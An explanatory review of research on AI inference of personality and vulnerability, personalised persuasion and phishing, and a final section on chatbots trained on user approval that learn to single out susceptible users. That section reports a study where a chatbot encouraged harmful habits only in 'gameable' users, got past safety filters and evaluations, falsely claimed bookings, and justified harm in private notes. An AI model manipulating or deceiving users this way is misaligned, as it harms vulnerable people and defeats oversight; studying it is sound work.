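| Hussain and colleagues | Life stories | Purpose-trained | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

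No trait is easiest to infer in every setting. Predictions from Facebook were most accurate for extraversion and openness, and Marengo and colleagues note that outsiders generally judge visible traits more easily. Neuroticism was the hardest trait to predict from Facebook but the easiest from the life stories, perhaps because people who recount their whole lives include what went wrong. The fine-tuned model, by contrast, was least accurate for openness. An accuracy figure for a trait therefore applies only to the kind of text it was measured on.

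### Whether newer models do better

The evidence that newer general models infer personality better is weak. In the preprint by Peters and Matz, GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for any single trait. GPT-5 mini, which is newer than both, did far worse, though it was tested on different people and a different kind of text. Zhu and colleagues note that other researchers found moderate agreement without specially training the model when people recorded video diaries or spoke their passing thoughts aloud, so the interviews may have been harder to infer personality from.

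Training on people with known scores has made a bigger difference than using a newer model. This matters because an agent that searches the web and writes a profile usually works without such training. Even late in 2026, researchers were publishing results on old models. Mainz University's November press release, *Chatbots with personality?*, announced that chatbots can identify personality traits in texts, based on a study of seven models that included ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5. The strongest current models may well do better than any in the table. But much of what a questionnaire asks about may never appear in a person's posts, which would limit even a better model.

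### The model's reasons and its confidence

Agents usually give reasons for their judgements, and a profile that quotes Marta looks more trustworthy than a score alone. *PsyTEx* (Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the judgements depend on such quotations. It had language models mark the passages that revealed a trait, then judge the text with those passages deleted. If the judgements depended on the marked passages, deleting them should have made the judgements much worse.

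On the student essays, GPT-4o classified people as high or low on each trait with an average accuracy of 57%, compared with about 50% by chance. Deleting the passages changed many of its labels but left the average accuracy at 57%, so the passages had affected its answers without making them more accurate overall. On a second collection of texts with finer scores, deleting the passages increased GPT-4o's errors for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion and left the error for neuroticism unchanged. In one example, ChatGPT quoted a sentence as evidence of narcissism, but a human reader might take it as gratitude, and the writer had a low narcissism score.

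The model's stated confidence is no better a guide. Piastra and Catellani asked GPT-4o how confident it was in its scores. On the essays, it was most confident about neuroticism (0.82 out of 1 on average), the trait where its scores differed most from the students' own. On Twitter, it was about as confident about openness (0.79), but its scores there had no useful relation to the questionnaire results. A reviewer who approves only the high-confidence statements in a profile may therefore not be filtering out the inaccurate ones.

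### Narcissism, manipulation and psychopathy

Claims about darker traits attract more attention than claims about conscientiousness. The Dark Triad is psychologists' name for narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate and deceive) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of empathy). In *Comparing machine learning methods for predicting dark triad personality traits* (2026), Leberecht, Nedderhoff, Zitzmann and Hecht predicted all three from the Facebook posts of 266 people. The StudyFinds headline *AI Can Tell If You’re a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026) goes well beyond what they tested.

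The data consisted of each person's 15 latest status updates and answers to three questionnaires. Software counted words of various kinds, such as swear words and words for emotions, and combined the counts with age and gender to give 144 measurements per person. The study then used these measurements to predict the questionnaire scores with seven statistical methods, none of them a language model. Random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was the most accurate for all three traits and clearly better in 15 of 18 comparisons with the other methods.

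This shows which of the seven methods was best, but not whether it was accurate, because the error scores have meaning only relative to one another, as StudyFinds reports among the limitations. *The dark side of Facebook* (Garcia and Sikström, 2013) gives a better idea of absolute accuracy. It used 15 updates from each of 304 people, also recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and Leberecht and colleagues apparently reused this dataset. Its predictions correlated at 0.29 with psychopathy, 0.16 with narcissism and 0.05 with Machiavellianism. Even the psychopathy result depends on 12 yes-or-no questions with a reliability of only 0.50.

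Leberecht and colleagues' models relied more on age and gender than on any words to predict Machiavellianism. A system can therefore score above chance by guessing that someone is a young man and assigning him the average score for young men, without having learned anything specific to him.

Language models don't yet infer dark personality traits reliably. All five that Bhandarkar and colleagues tested made larger errors for psychopathy than for any other trait. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025) found little earlier evidence that anyone could infer dark traits reliably from online discussions. In *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced*, Hedrih (2026) reports that the study's participants with stronger dark traits said they behaved less civilly online. However, their Reddit comments were no more toxic than other participants' and showed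 no distinctive linguistic features.

### Depression, distress and loneliness

An agent's most sensitive claims are about mental state. Zhu, Jin and Coifman compared participants who had at least one depressive symptom with those who had none. They found that GPT-4o mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting the shifts in neuroticism and conscientiousness that went with symptoms. Yet across all participants, its neuroticism scores had a correlation of −0.09 with participants' own scores. A model may detect an average difference between two groups and still be unable to identify which group a given person belongs to.

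A threshold of one symptom is also low, since a person who has been sleeping badly might meet it. The paper describes the source of its labels in two ways, as structured interviews by trained clinicians and as a survey similar to the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form. These are different standards, and readers need to know which one the models had to match.

University of Liverpool's *People with personality disorders often use language differently* describes essays by 530 people and conversations between 64 couples, in which people with more disordered personalities used more negative emotion words, even on mundane topics. These too are differences between groups, and plenty of people without a disorder write angry posts. The Liverpool researchers also studied nearly 67,000 Reddit posts by 992 people who had reported their own diagnoses, but Ernala and colleagues found that this kind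 of substitute for a clinical diagnosis generalises poorly. Disorders may also be harder to infer than traits, since the life stories from St. Louis matched the Big Five better than they matched the official categories of personality disorder.

None of these studies measured loneliness. An agent that calls Marta lonely may be right, but its success in inferring extraversion or neuroticism is not evidence that she is lonely. To test the claim, researchers would need volunteers to fill in a loneliness scale during the same weeks they write the posts.

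### Differences between groups and languages

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Women made up 74% of the Italian Facebook sample, and a similar share was aged 18 to 25. Men made up 94% of the sample of Zhu, Jin and Coifman, and everyone in the life-story study was near retirement. A result from any of these groups may not apply to Marta. Hussain and colleagues checked whether their predictions varied with gender and found a weak link for openness only (a correlation of 0.13). But this check doesn't measure whether the predictions are equally accurate for men and women, because a system could give both the same average score and still be right much more often about one of them.

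Longer transcripts also gave more accurate predictions. In the life stories, R² for extraversion was 0.35 for people who spoke fewer than 1,500 words and 0.62 for those who spoke more than 3,500. The personality of people who say little is therefore harder to infer, and what is inferred about them is also harder to fact-check.

The language of the posts may matter, but the existing results can't isolate its effect. The average correlation in the Italian study was about 0.17, or 0.25 after correcting for questionnaire error, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4 in the study by Peters and Matz. The Italian users had also posted less, and Marengo and colleagues removed the influence of age and sex from their figures. A fair comparison would need similar people, equal amounts of text and the same questionnaire in both languages.

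### Why approval of one's own profile is weak evidence

Asking people whether a profile describes them can be a misleading test of its accuracy. In a classroom experiment published in 1949, the American psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a questionnaire about their interests and, a week later, handed each of them a personality sketch that seemed to be based on their answers. The students rated how well the sketch described them on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. They then learned that they had all received the same text, which Forer had taken mostly from an astrology book. It told them, among other things, that they tended to be critical of themselves and needed other people to like them.

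Psychologists later named this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. It works partly because some of the statements are true of most people. Others cover both possibilities, such as being sociable at some times and reserved at others. Readers also supply the details. When Marta reads that she finds it hard to trust people, she thinks of her former husband, and the sentence seems to be about him.

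Unlike Forer's sketch, an agent's profile surrounds its vague statements with accurate facts. After reading a page about her divorce, her job and her street, Marta has good reason to think that the system knows her, and she may accept the psychological claims too. Statements about vulnerability are especially easy to accept because nearly everyone is sometimes lonely or worried about money. Forer's worthless sketch earned 4.3 out of 5, so the high rating of 4.73 that participants in the Social-HUMINT study gave the attributes inferred about them is hard to interpret without knowing how they would have rated attributes inferred about someone else.

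The remedy is to have participants choose between their own profile and a stranger's without knowing which is which. If the profiles contain only Barnum statements, people will pick their own about half the time. With 20 participants, about 10 would choose correctly, and luck would produce 15 or more correct choices only about 2% of the time.

The test is easy to spoil. Marta will recognise her own profile if it mentions her town or her divorce, so researchers have to remove the facts and leave only the psychological description. The other profile should describe a stranger of similar age, gender and circumstances. If it describes a 20-year-old student, Marta can choose correctly even if the system has produced only a stereotype of divorced women in their forties. The same system should write both profiles, and they should be about equally long and equally flattering.

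A participant may recognize her own profile over a stranger's from one accurate sentence, such as one about her perfectionism, so a correct choice doesn't mean that the whole profile is right. Researchers can get more detail by mixing statements from the two profiles and having each participant mark every statement as true or false. If participants accept 85% of the statements about themselves and 80% of those about strangers, only the five-point difference reflects knowledge of the individual. Researchers can also calculate this difference for each kind of statement, so that accuracy about tidiness isn't counted as accuracy about loneliness.

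This test still depends on what people know and will admit about themselves. For a trait such as narcissism, a close friend could make the choice instead.

### From a trait score to a vulnerability

Suppose Marta's profile passes all of these checks, and a good questionnaire confirms that she is high in neuroticism. The score doesn't show what she worries about or how she acts when worried. She might take an expensive loan to make the worry stop, or read the contract three times and refuse to sign.

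Guessing a weakness from a trait can also go badly wrong, for example by assuming that manipulative people are hard to fool. *Dark Triad personalities may be easier to scam than you’d think* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which people with more antagonistic traits seemed more prone to fall for phishing emails, possibly because they were worse at recognising other people's intentions.

A trait score also discards information that may matter more than the trait. Hussain and colleagues found stories about job loss, illness and isolation in the passages their model weighted most heavily for neuroticism. Each of these circumstances could expose a person to a different kind of harm. Someone who has lost a job may be open to a fake job offer, and someone who is ill to a fake cure, but the model gives both a high score for neuroticism.

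## Testing whether a profile predicts what will influence a person

Even if a profile describes Marta accurately, it may not predict how she will respond to an attempt at influence (the third claim in the chain), and a message based on it may not work better than a generic one (the fourth).

### The Social-HUMINT ranking test

Casoria and Romano used one group of people to test the path from facts about a person to that person's response. They recruited 14 cybersecurity professionals from their own network, all with active public Facebook and LinkedIn accounts, and their pipeline profiled each one. A profile took about eight and a half minutes and cost about 16 US cents.

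The participants read their own reports, marked each extracted fact as correct or incorrect, and noted any that were missing. The pipeline found 711 correct facts, reported 15 incorrect ones and missed 25, which gives the F1 of 97.3%. Twenty of the 25 omissions came from the participant with the most material online, so the pipeline may do worse on people with a lot of material online.

The average rating of 4.73 out of 5 covered 18 inferences about each participant's skills, interests, career direction, writing tone, main language and caution about privacy. None concerned a mental state or a weakness, and few people would object to an inference about their main language. The pipeline's average confidence in its inferences was only 4.05. Casoria and Romano conclude that it was underconfident, but the same gap would appear if the participants were generous raters. The gap was widest for career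 trajectory, where claims are easy to accept but hard to check. Participants rated those inferences 4.86, while the pipeline's confidence in them was 3.31.

In the test of response, each participant answered 12 questions about career, communication and interests. For each question, the participant ranked four options derived from their profile, and the system predicted the ranking.

Casoria and Romano scored the predictions with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose a system predicts that Marta will rank four evening courses in the order pottery, Italian, bookkeeping, first aid, but she ranks them Italian, pottery, first aid, bookkeeping. Of the six possible pairs, the system put four in the right order and two in the wrong order (pottery and Italian, bookkeeping and first aid). Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided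 by the total number of pairs, which gives (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. A perfect prediction scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and random guesses average 0.

The mean tau in the study was 0.36, so a typical prediction was about as good as this one, in which the system got Marta's favourite wrong. The system picked the participant's first choice about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and got the whole order right 15% of the time, compared with about 4% by chance. All 14 participants had a positive average, which chance alone would produce only about once in 16,000 tries. But 29% of the individual rankings had a tau of zero or less.

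Random guessing is also a weak baseline. If most cybersecurity professionals prefer a short, formal message to a chatty one, a system can beat chance by predicting that preference for everyone, without having learned anything about the individual. The results fit this explanation fairly well. Predictions were best for communication (a mean tau of 0.54), where people in one profession probably have similar tastes, and worse for career (0.30) and personal interests (0.23), where they probably differ more. Casoria and Romano's own explanation is that writing style and privacy habits are stable and show up in every post, while evidence of interests is sparse. To test which explanation is right, the system could predict each person's ranking again from a colleague's profile. If it did nearly as well, most of its success would come from what the participants had in common.

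The participants had also just read their reports, which may have led them to make choices that fitted the description. They were all careful about privacy and worked in a field that teaches people to recognise manipulation, so others might choose differently. They rated their profiles 3.9 out of 5 for likely effectiveness against a real target, but this is an informed opinion, since nobody tried to deceive them.

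The study therefore supports a modest version of the third claim, that an easily built profile predicts some of a person's stated preferences better than chance. It didn't test the fourth claim, and Casoria and Romano propose comparing tailored and untailored approaches as a next step.

### When personal details help a phishing message

Accurate facts can make a deceptive message more believable even if the profile contains no psychological information. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 working adults in the United States, who knew they were judging simulated phishing emails. Participants supplied some facts about their work. GPT-4o then wrote up to eight emails for each person at four levels of detail, from the workplace's name alone to specifics about the person's job and colleagues. Participants rated how convincing each email was and said what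 they would do with it.

The average rating rose from 56.6 out of 100 at the lowest level of detail to 64.3 at the highest, and the share of answers in which people said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. At the two middle levels, this share was about 36%, which was not clearly different from the share at the lowest level. The standard deviation of the ratings was about 30, so the rise of nearly eight points in the average rating was only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

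The participants' explanations suggest why extra detail didn't help more. Participants cited how well a message fitted their work 220 times as a reason to believe it and 109 times as a reason to doubt it. One person doubted an email about lesson plans because they had never had to write any. Others found the details too vague to be real. All of these emails started from facts the participants had typed in themselves, so many of the mistakes probably arose when the model embellished those facts. An agent that collects its facts online would add other errors, such as an old job or a namesake's employer, and would probably gain less from personalisation than GPT-4o did here.

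Francia and colleagues also used the survey to test whether age, gender, previous exposure to phishing or confidence in spotting it predicted people's answers or changed the effect of added detail. None of the 16 tests was significant after correction for the number of tests. The results don't support assuming from a profile that older or less confident people are easier targets, although a survey of 180 people could easily have missed small differences.

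The survey recorded what people said they would do, and people who know that an email is fake may be bolder or more suspicious than they would be at work. Even the least detailed emails named the employer, so the survey had no fully generic message for comparison. Because the emails drew on facts about people's jobs, the results also don't show whether it helps to know that someone is anxious or lonely.

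### Influence without a diagnosis

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated part of a romance-baiting scam, in which a fraudster befriends someone online for weeks before proposing a fake investment. Volunteers texted with a human and a language-model agent for seven days, without knowing that one of them was an agent. Both partners had similar personas and followed the same general plan of friendly, platonic conversation. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

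Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the agent more than the human partner (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). Ten of them (46%) installed the app the agent recommended, and four (18%) installed the one the human recommended. If those four also installed the agent's app, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, but if none of them did, the figure would be about 18%. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool.

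Gressel and colleagues point out that the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not practised fraudsters. The volunteers also sent the agent 70% to 80% of all their messages, which gave it many more opportunities to gain their trust. The study is good evidence that a language model can earn a stranger's trust within a week, but weak evidence about how it would compare with a professional fraudster.

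The agent began with a persona and an agenda but no dossier on the person it was talking to. It kept a summary of each day's chat, so it learned about people from what they chose to tell it. One volunteer described it as a very good listener who made them feel heard and understood. Most people, whatever their personality, would probably like that in a friend.

A much larger experiment on donations also used no profiles. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had nearly 2,900 people chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, or have a control conversation about an unrelated topic. Afterwards, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model used the same strategy for everybody, explaining in concrete terms what a donation achieves. People gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after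 talking to the model, and 6.6 pence more after talking to a fundraiser.

In the same researchers' experiments on political opinions, how persuasive a conversation was correlated closely with the number of checkable factual claims in it. When they limited the model to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over coached elite debaters disappeared. This suggests that the model persuaded people mainly by giving them more information, which requires no insight into the listener. The shift in political opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

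Results like these make it even harder to infer a diagnosis from a successful attempt. If an agent classifies Marta as craving attention and she sends a long reply to its warm message, someone would still need to know how often people without that craving reply at similar length.

A profile also has to meet a higher standard when generic messages are persuasive. A tailored message that would outperform a clumsy form letter may be no more effective than a message a current model can write for everyone. People can also be at risk even if no system has found a weakness in them. Stricter privacy settings would not have protected the participants in either experiment, because the models did not need their posts. A profile may still help in choosing whom to approach, but that advantage shrinks as approaching everyone becomes cheaper.

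### The dispute over tailoring

Matching a message to someone's personality could plausibly make it more persuasive. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* explains that a message that fits a person's traits can seem more relevant and lead them to connect it with themselves. In early experiments described in *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), Matz and colleagues had GPT-3 write messages to match people's Big Five traits, and these were more persuasive than generic ones.

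*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that, in an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a persuader that had no personal data. If half of people would have agreed without personalisation, that increase would raise the share to about 64%. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), however, describes the experiment as a contest between GPT-4 with demographic information and human debaters. If the 81.2% comes from that contest, it combines the effect of personal data with any advantage GPT-4 has over people, so it doesn't measure the effect of tailoring alone.

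*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of personality. In the preregistered part, 100 people filled in a Big Five questionnaire and then had two conversations with GPT-4.1, which imitated their own personality in one and its exact opposite in the other. People felt closer to the version that resembled them (Cohen's d = 0.57, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect), and 64% preferred it.

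Participants may have preferred the chatbot that copied them partly because it was more pleasant, not just similar. It wrote markedly more positive messages and fewer negative ones, as one would expect if most participants described themselves as agreeable, since the opposite version would then be disagreeable. A generic polite chatbot might have done just as well. An earlier experiment in the same paper also suggests this. More anxious participants felt closer to a chatbot that imitated anxiety than less anxious participants did, but participants as a whole still much preferred the calm version.

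Feeling close to a chatbot also doesn't mean a person will do what it asks. *Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but didn't consistently change what they donated.

Research on political advertising gives similar partial support. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* compared ads that matched or mismatched people's openness to experience. The matched ads were more persuasive, and warning people about the targeting didn't eliminate that advantage. However, comparing matched with mismatched ads can't establish whether matched ads are more persuasive than generic ones.

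*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against a large effect from personalisation. In the study, 19 language models discussed politics with almost 77,000 British adults. For some conversations, the researchers gave the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. For others, they used a model trained on such data along with age, gender, party and other details. Personalisation shifted opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 2.29 points more than telling it only to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, was less effective than that basic instruction.

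With so many participants, the estimate is precise, and the effect is small. It doesn't answer the question about personality, because the models had people's opinions and demographics but no trait scores. Still, someone's own reasons for an opinion ought to be at least as useful in an argument as their level of extraversion. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes an older GPT-3 experiment by Argyle and colleagues that also found only modest gains over a well-made generic message.

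Few studies include matched, mismatched and generic messages together. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) does so in two preregistered experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short appeals from cancer charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. People wrote three of the appeals and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set of three included one appeal matched to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, one meant for the opposite kind of person and one for a general audience.

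In the first experiment, the personalised appeals did not raise significantly larger donations than the generic ones, and the falsely personalised ones did worse. In the second, donors gave 7.2 percentage points more of their donations to the personalised appeals than to the generic ones. The table gives the averages from the second experiment.

| Type of appeal | Share of the bonus per appeal, human and AI writers | Persuasiveness of the AI's appeals, rated 1 to 7 |
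|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 13.7% | 4.93 |
| Generic | 11.1% | 4.94 |
| Falsely personalised | 11.0% | 4.55 |

The gain in donations has an effect size of 0.13, below the usual threshold for a small effect (0.2). Its source is also hard to identify, because the AI's appeals were the same in both experiments but the human writers were different. Behavioural science students wrote for assigned audiences in the first experiment, and lay people wrote for others like themselves in the second. In contrast to the donation results, participants rated the AI's personalised appeals as no more persuasive than its generic ones, and only the false personalisation affected the ratings.

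Part of the disagreement in the field arises because some studies don't include generic appeals for comparison. In Caffier and colleagues' first experiment, matched appeals beat mismatched ones, which could have been reported as evidence that matching works if the generic appeals had been left out. Including them showed that the difference came from the harm done by bad matches. Castiello's 0.57 and the results on openness come from designs without generic appeals, so neither can be read as the gain from tailoring.

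In the available experiments, messages tailored to demographics and opinions have only a small average advantage over a good generic message, which supports the sceptics. The evidence on personality is more limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation, and later experiments that match messages to personality mostly measure liking or compare a match with its opposite. A small average effect could also hide a large effect on a few people, though nobody has yet shown that it does. This would matter a great deal if those people were the vulnerable ones.

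The personality experiments used questionnaire scores, but an agent would have to infer traits from posts, and even a real benefit from matching could then vanish. Suppose a message matched to someone's true trait brings in four more sign-ups per 100 people than a generic message, and a mismatched one brings in four fewer. An agent whose scores correlate at 0.20 with the questionnaire, as in the better results from the Italian Facebook study, would place about 56 people in 100 in the correct half of the scale and 44 in the wrong half. The average gain would be 0.56 × 4 − 0.44 × 4, or about half a sign-up per 100 people. If mismatches hurt more than matches help, as in the first donation experiment, the agent could do better by sending everyone the generic message.

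### A trial of matched, mismatched and generic messages

An ethical trial would recruit volunteers who agree to let an agent read their public posts and to receive several messages over the following weeks. The researchers would tell them in advance that some details of the study were being withheld until the end, then explain everything and offer to delete their data. Gressel and colleagues obtained ethical approval for a similar arrangement. They screened volunteers for severe distress, reviewed the conversations twice a day and had rules for stopping. A trial about vulnerability needs at least these precautions, and its messages should never mention an illness, a bereavement or a debt.

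The response measured has to be a harmless action, such as donating part of a bonus or signing up for a free course. Ratings of how persuasive a message seems are a useful supplement, but the donation experiments show that ratings don't always match behaviour.

Before sending anything, the agent would write all the profiles and predict who will respond, and the researchers would store both where nobody could alter them. The volunteers would also fill in a questionnaire on the relevant trait. A computer would then assign each person at random to one of four groups:

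- The matched group gets a message written to fit the person's own profile.
- The mismatched group gets a message written to fit another volunteer's profile.
- The generic group gets the best message the same model can write for a general audience.
- The control group gets no message.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in sign-ups must come from the messages or from luck. Messages for all three groups should make the same offer, contain the same facts and be equally long. Otherwise, the matched message might get more sign-ups because it is more informative. The matched message should also leave out personal details such as Marta's street or employer, since recognizing them could increase her trust or alarm her regardless of her personality. A mismatched message based on another volunteer's profile is a fairer comparison than one based on the person's exact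 opposite, which nearly everyone might dislike.

The pattern of results would separate explanations that existing studies leave tangled.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Matched beats generic and mismatched | Tailoring to the profile adds something |
| Matched ties with generic, and both beat mismatched | Bad tailoring does harm, but good tailoring adds nothing |
| All three tie, and all beat no message | The message works on people in general |
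| None beats no message | Nothing in the trial influenced this behaviour |

The generic group would also test the third claim, because everyone in it gets the same message. If the people the agent called susceptible sign up more often than the rest, the profile predicts response. The researchers should compare the agent's predictions with predictions from age and gender alone, to check whether the profile adds anything beyond a stereotype. They could also split the matched group in two and base one half's messages on questionnaire scores instead of the agent's inferences. If the questionnaire-based messages beat the generic one and the agent's messages don't, tailoring works and the problem is the agent's inferences.

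The main obstacle is recruiting enough participants. If a generic message persuades 20% of people to sign up and one matched to their profiles persuades 22%, researchers need about 6,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Casoria and Romano had 14 participants, and Gressel and colleagues had 22. Large online experiments have recruited enough people, but they didn't require participants to hand over years of posts.

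Results from small requests may also not hold for large ones. Marta might readily give away ten cents after a friendly message but become very careful when someone asks for her savings. Researchers can't ethically test a request for someone's savings, but they can vary the effort they ask for within harmless limits, from a click to an hour-long course, and see whether any advantage of the matched message grows or shrinks as the request gets larger.

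## Testing whether chatbots single out susceptible users

A chatbot can single out vulnerable people without being asked to assess them or writing a profile. For example, its training may lead it to answer lonely users differently from everyone else. Because this produces no list of flagged people, a checker can find evidence of it only in the replies.

### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulations how chatbots can come to single out susceptible users without anyone intending it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to write replies like those that were rated highly. Developers usually pay people to rate replies, but ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up, are free and show what customers like, so companies have a reason to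 train on them too.

The users were simulated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote their backgrounds and opening messages, and smaller models rated the chatbot's replies on their behalf. In one scenario, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users struggling with smoking, gambling or a similar habit. Some of them were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. A gameable smoker might rate a chatbot highly for telling him to keep smoking, while other smokers preferred help with quitting.

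After training, the chatbot encouraged the gameable users' habits but still gave the others sensible advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable.

A hypothetical example shows why the training favours this. Suppose 2 of 100 users are gameable and every user rates the chatbot from 1 to 10.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from each of 98 ordinary users | Rating from each of 2 gameable users | Average |
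|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone's habit | 3 | 9 | 3.12 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone lowers the average so much that training would soon eliminate that behavior. Encouraging only the gameable users gives the best average, but it is just 0.1 points higher than giving everyone sound advice, a difference that looks too small to matter.

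The training method can increase that lead. In each round, the researchers sampled 160 conversations and used the ten highest-rated as examples to imitate and the ten lowest-rated as examples to avoid. With 2% of users gameable, about three of the 160 conversations would involve one. In the invented case, an encouraging reply to a gameable user scores 9 and the best reply to anyone else scores 8, so the encouraging reply always makes the top ten. If all three gameable users got such replies, 2% of users would supply 30% of the examples to imitate. Sound advice to a gameable user scores 4 and becomes one of the examples to avoid.

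Over many rounds, the chatbot becomes more encouraging toward users who resemble the gameable ones. To do this, it needs only some feature of the text that tends to go with high ratings for encouragement, not a concept of vulnerability.

In the main experiment, that feature was easy to find because the background notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held when the notes didn't imply this. That makes the finding more robust, but the chatbot may have detected some other difference between the two sets of machine-written backgrounds. The results don't show that it could recognise a gullible person from ordinary conversation.

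The usual safeguards did not work well. Adding safety examples made little difference in the therapy scenario, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In a scenario where a booking system kept failing, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that it had booked the ticket, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the problem either. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original, presumably because the tests included nobody like those users.

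Checking the chatbot's reasoning was no more reliable. When the researchers let a trained chatbot write private notes before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice there as good for the user.

### Later tests of the finding

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated the experiment on 11 models with a different training method. This method compares five replies to the same message, so training can reinforce a harmful strategy only if the model already uses it occasionally. Only one of the three scenarios, therapy, described the user's character explicitly. In the other two, the chatbot had to infer from a message's style whether the user wanted validation or held entrenched political views, though another model had rewritten some messages to make the style more distinct.

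They scored how harmfully each chatbot treated gameable users compared with the rest. In the therapy scenario, larger models exploited gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). In the other two scenarios, general advice and political questions, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72). Further experiments traced the reversal to features such as the therapist role and whether the cues were explicit or implied. One explanation is that larger models have learned more caution about therapy but are also better at inferring a user's unstated wishes.

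So selective exploitation doesn't depend on one training method, and a larger model isn't necessarily safer. But half of the users in this study were gameable, so it didn't test the 2% result. The models were also old and small, with at most 14 billion parameters, compared with up to 27 billion in the earlier study. We can't infer much from either result about the size of the effect in the best current models.

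Companies do train on signals like these. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts which replies will earn a "Love" reaction from real users of a chat platform. Its developers compared its predictions for ten earlier versions of the chatbot with the reactions those versions received in live tests. The paper shows that training on approval is a realistic concern, but not that the platform's chatbot targeted anyone.

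*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real people. The researchers trained models on people's ratings of chatbot replies, then invited 530 of those people back two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the models trained on ratings, which were also more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Training on real people's ratings can therefore push a chatbot in the direction the simulations suggest. However, participants only marginally preferred a model tuned to their own ratings over one tuned to everybody's. The study didn't measure vulnerability, so it can't show whether vulnerable people received more flattery than others.

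Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant in a copy of the experiment. The simulated users ranked the four models in much the same order as the real participants did, but predicted individuals' judgements poorly. This is a serious problem for research on targeting, which depends on differences between individuals' reactions. Williams and colleagues argue that their simulated users need only resemble a small minority of real users. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that targeting can happen, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often targeting occurs.

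### What ChatGPT has stored about its users

In the therapy scenario, the chatbot received a note about each user's age, job, problems and character, which the paper's examples label as the AI's memory. Real chatbots also keep notes about users. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper for the ACM Web Conference, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined the notes ChatGPT had saved about people in the United States and Europe. Eighty users requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to the researchers. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of them.

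ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries on its own. The researchers counted an entry as automatic if the user's preceding message didn't contain a word such as "remember", "save" or "store". This method would miss requests such as "keep this in mind", so the true share may be slightly lower. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched more broadly, allowing for misspellings and several languages. They still found that over 95% of entries were automatic among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

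Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of the entries. They defined this broadly to include desires, intentions, beliefs, knowledge, perceptions, emotions and non-literal remarks, so the figure doesn't measure how many entries reveal a weakness. Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded a desire, which can be harmless, such as a wish to learn Italian. Only 14% recorded an emotion, or about 7% of all entries. GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels agreed with those of two researchers 93% of the time on a sample.

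Some entries would still be useful to someone looking for a vulnerable person. One recorded that a user felt lonely at times and wanted more companionship. Another noted that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. This resembles the dependence that Williams and colleagues wrote into their gameable users, so a real chatbot does receive such cues. About 35% of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive details unless the user asked.

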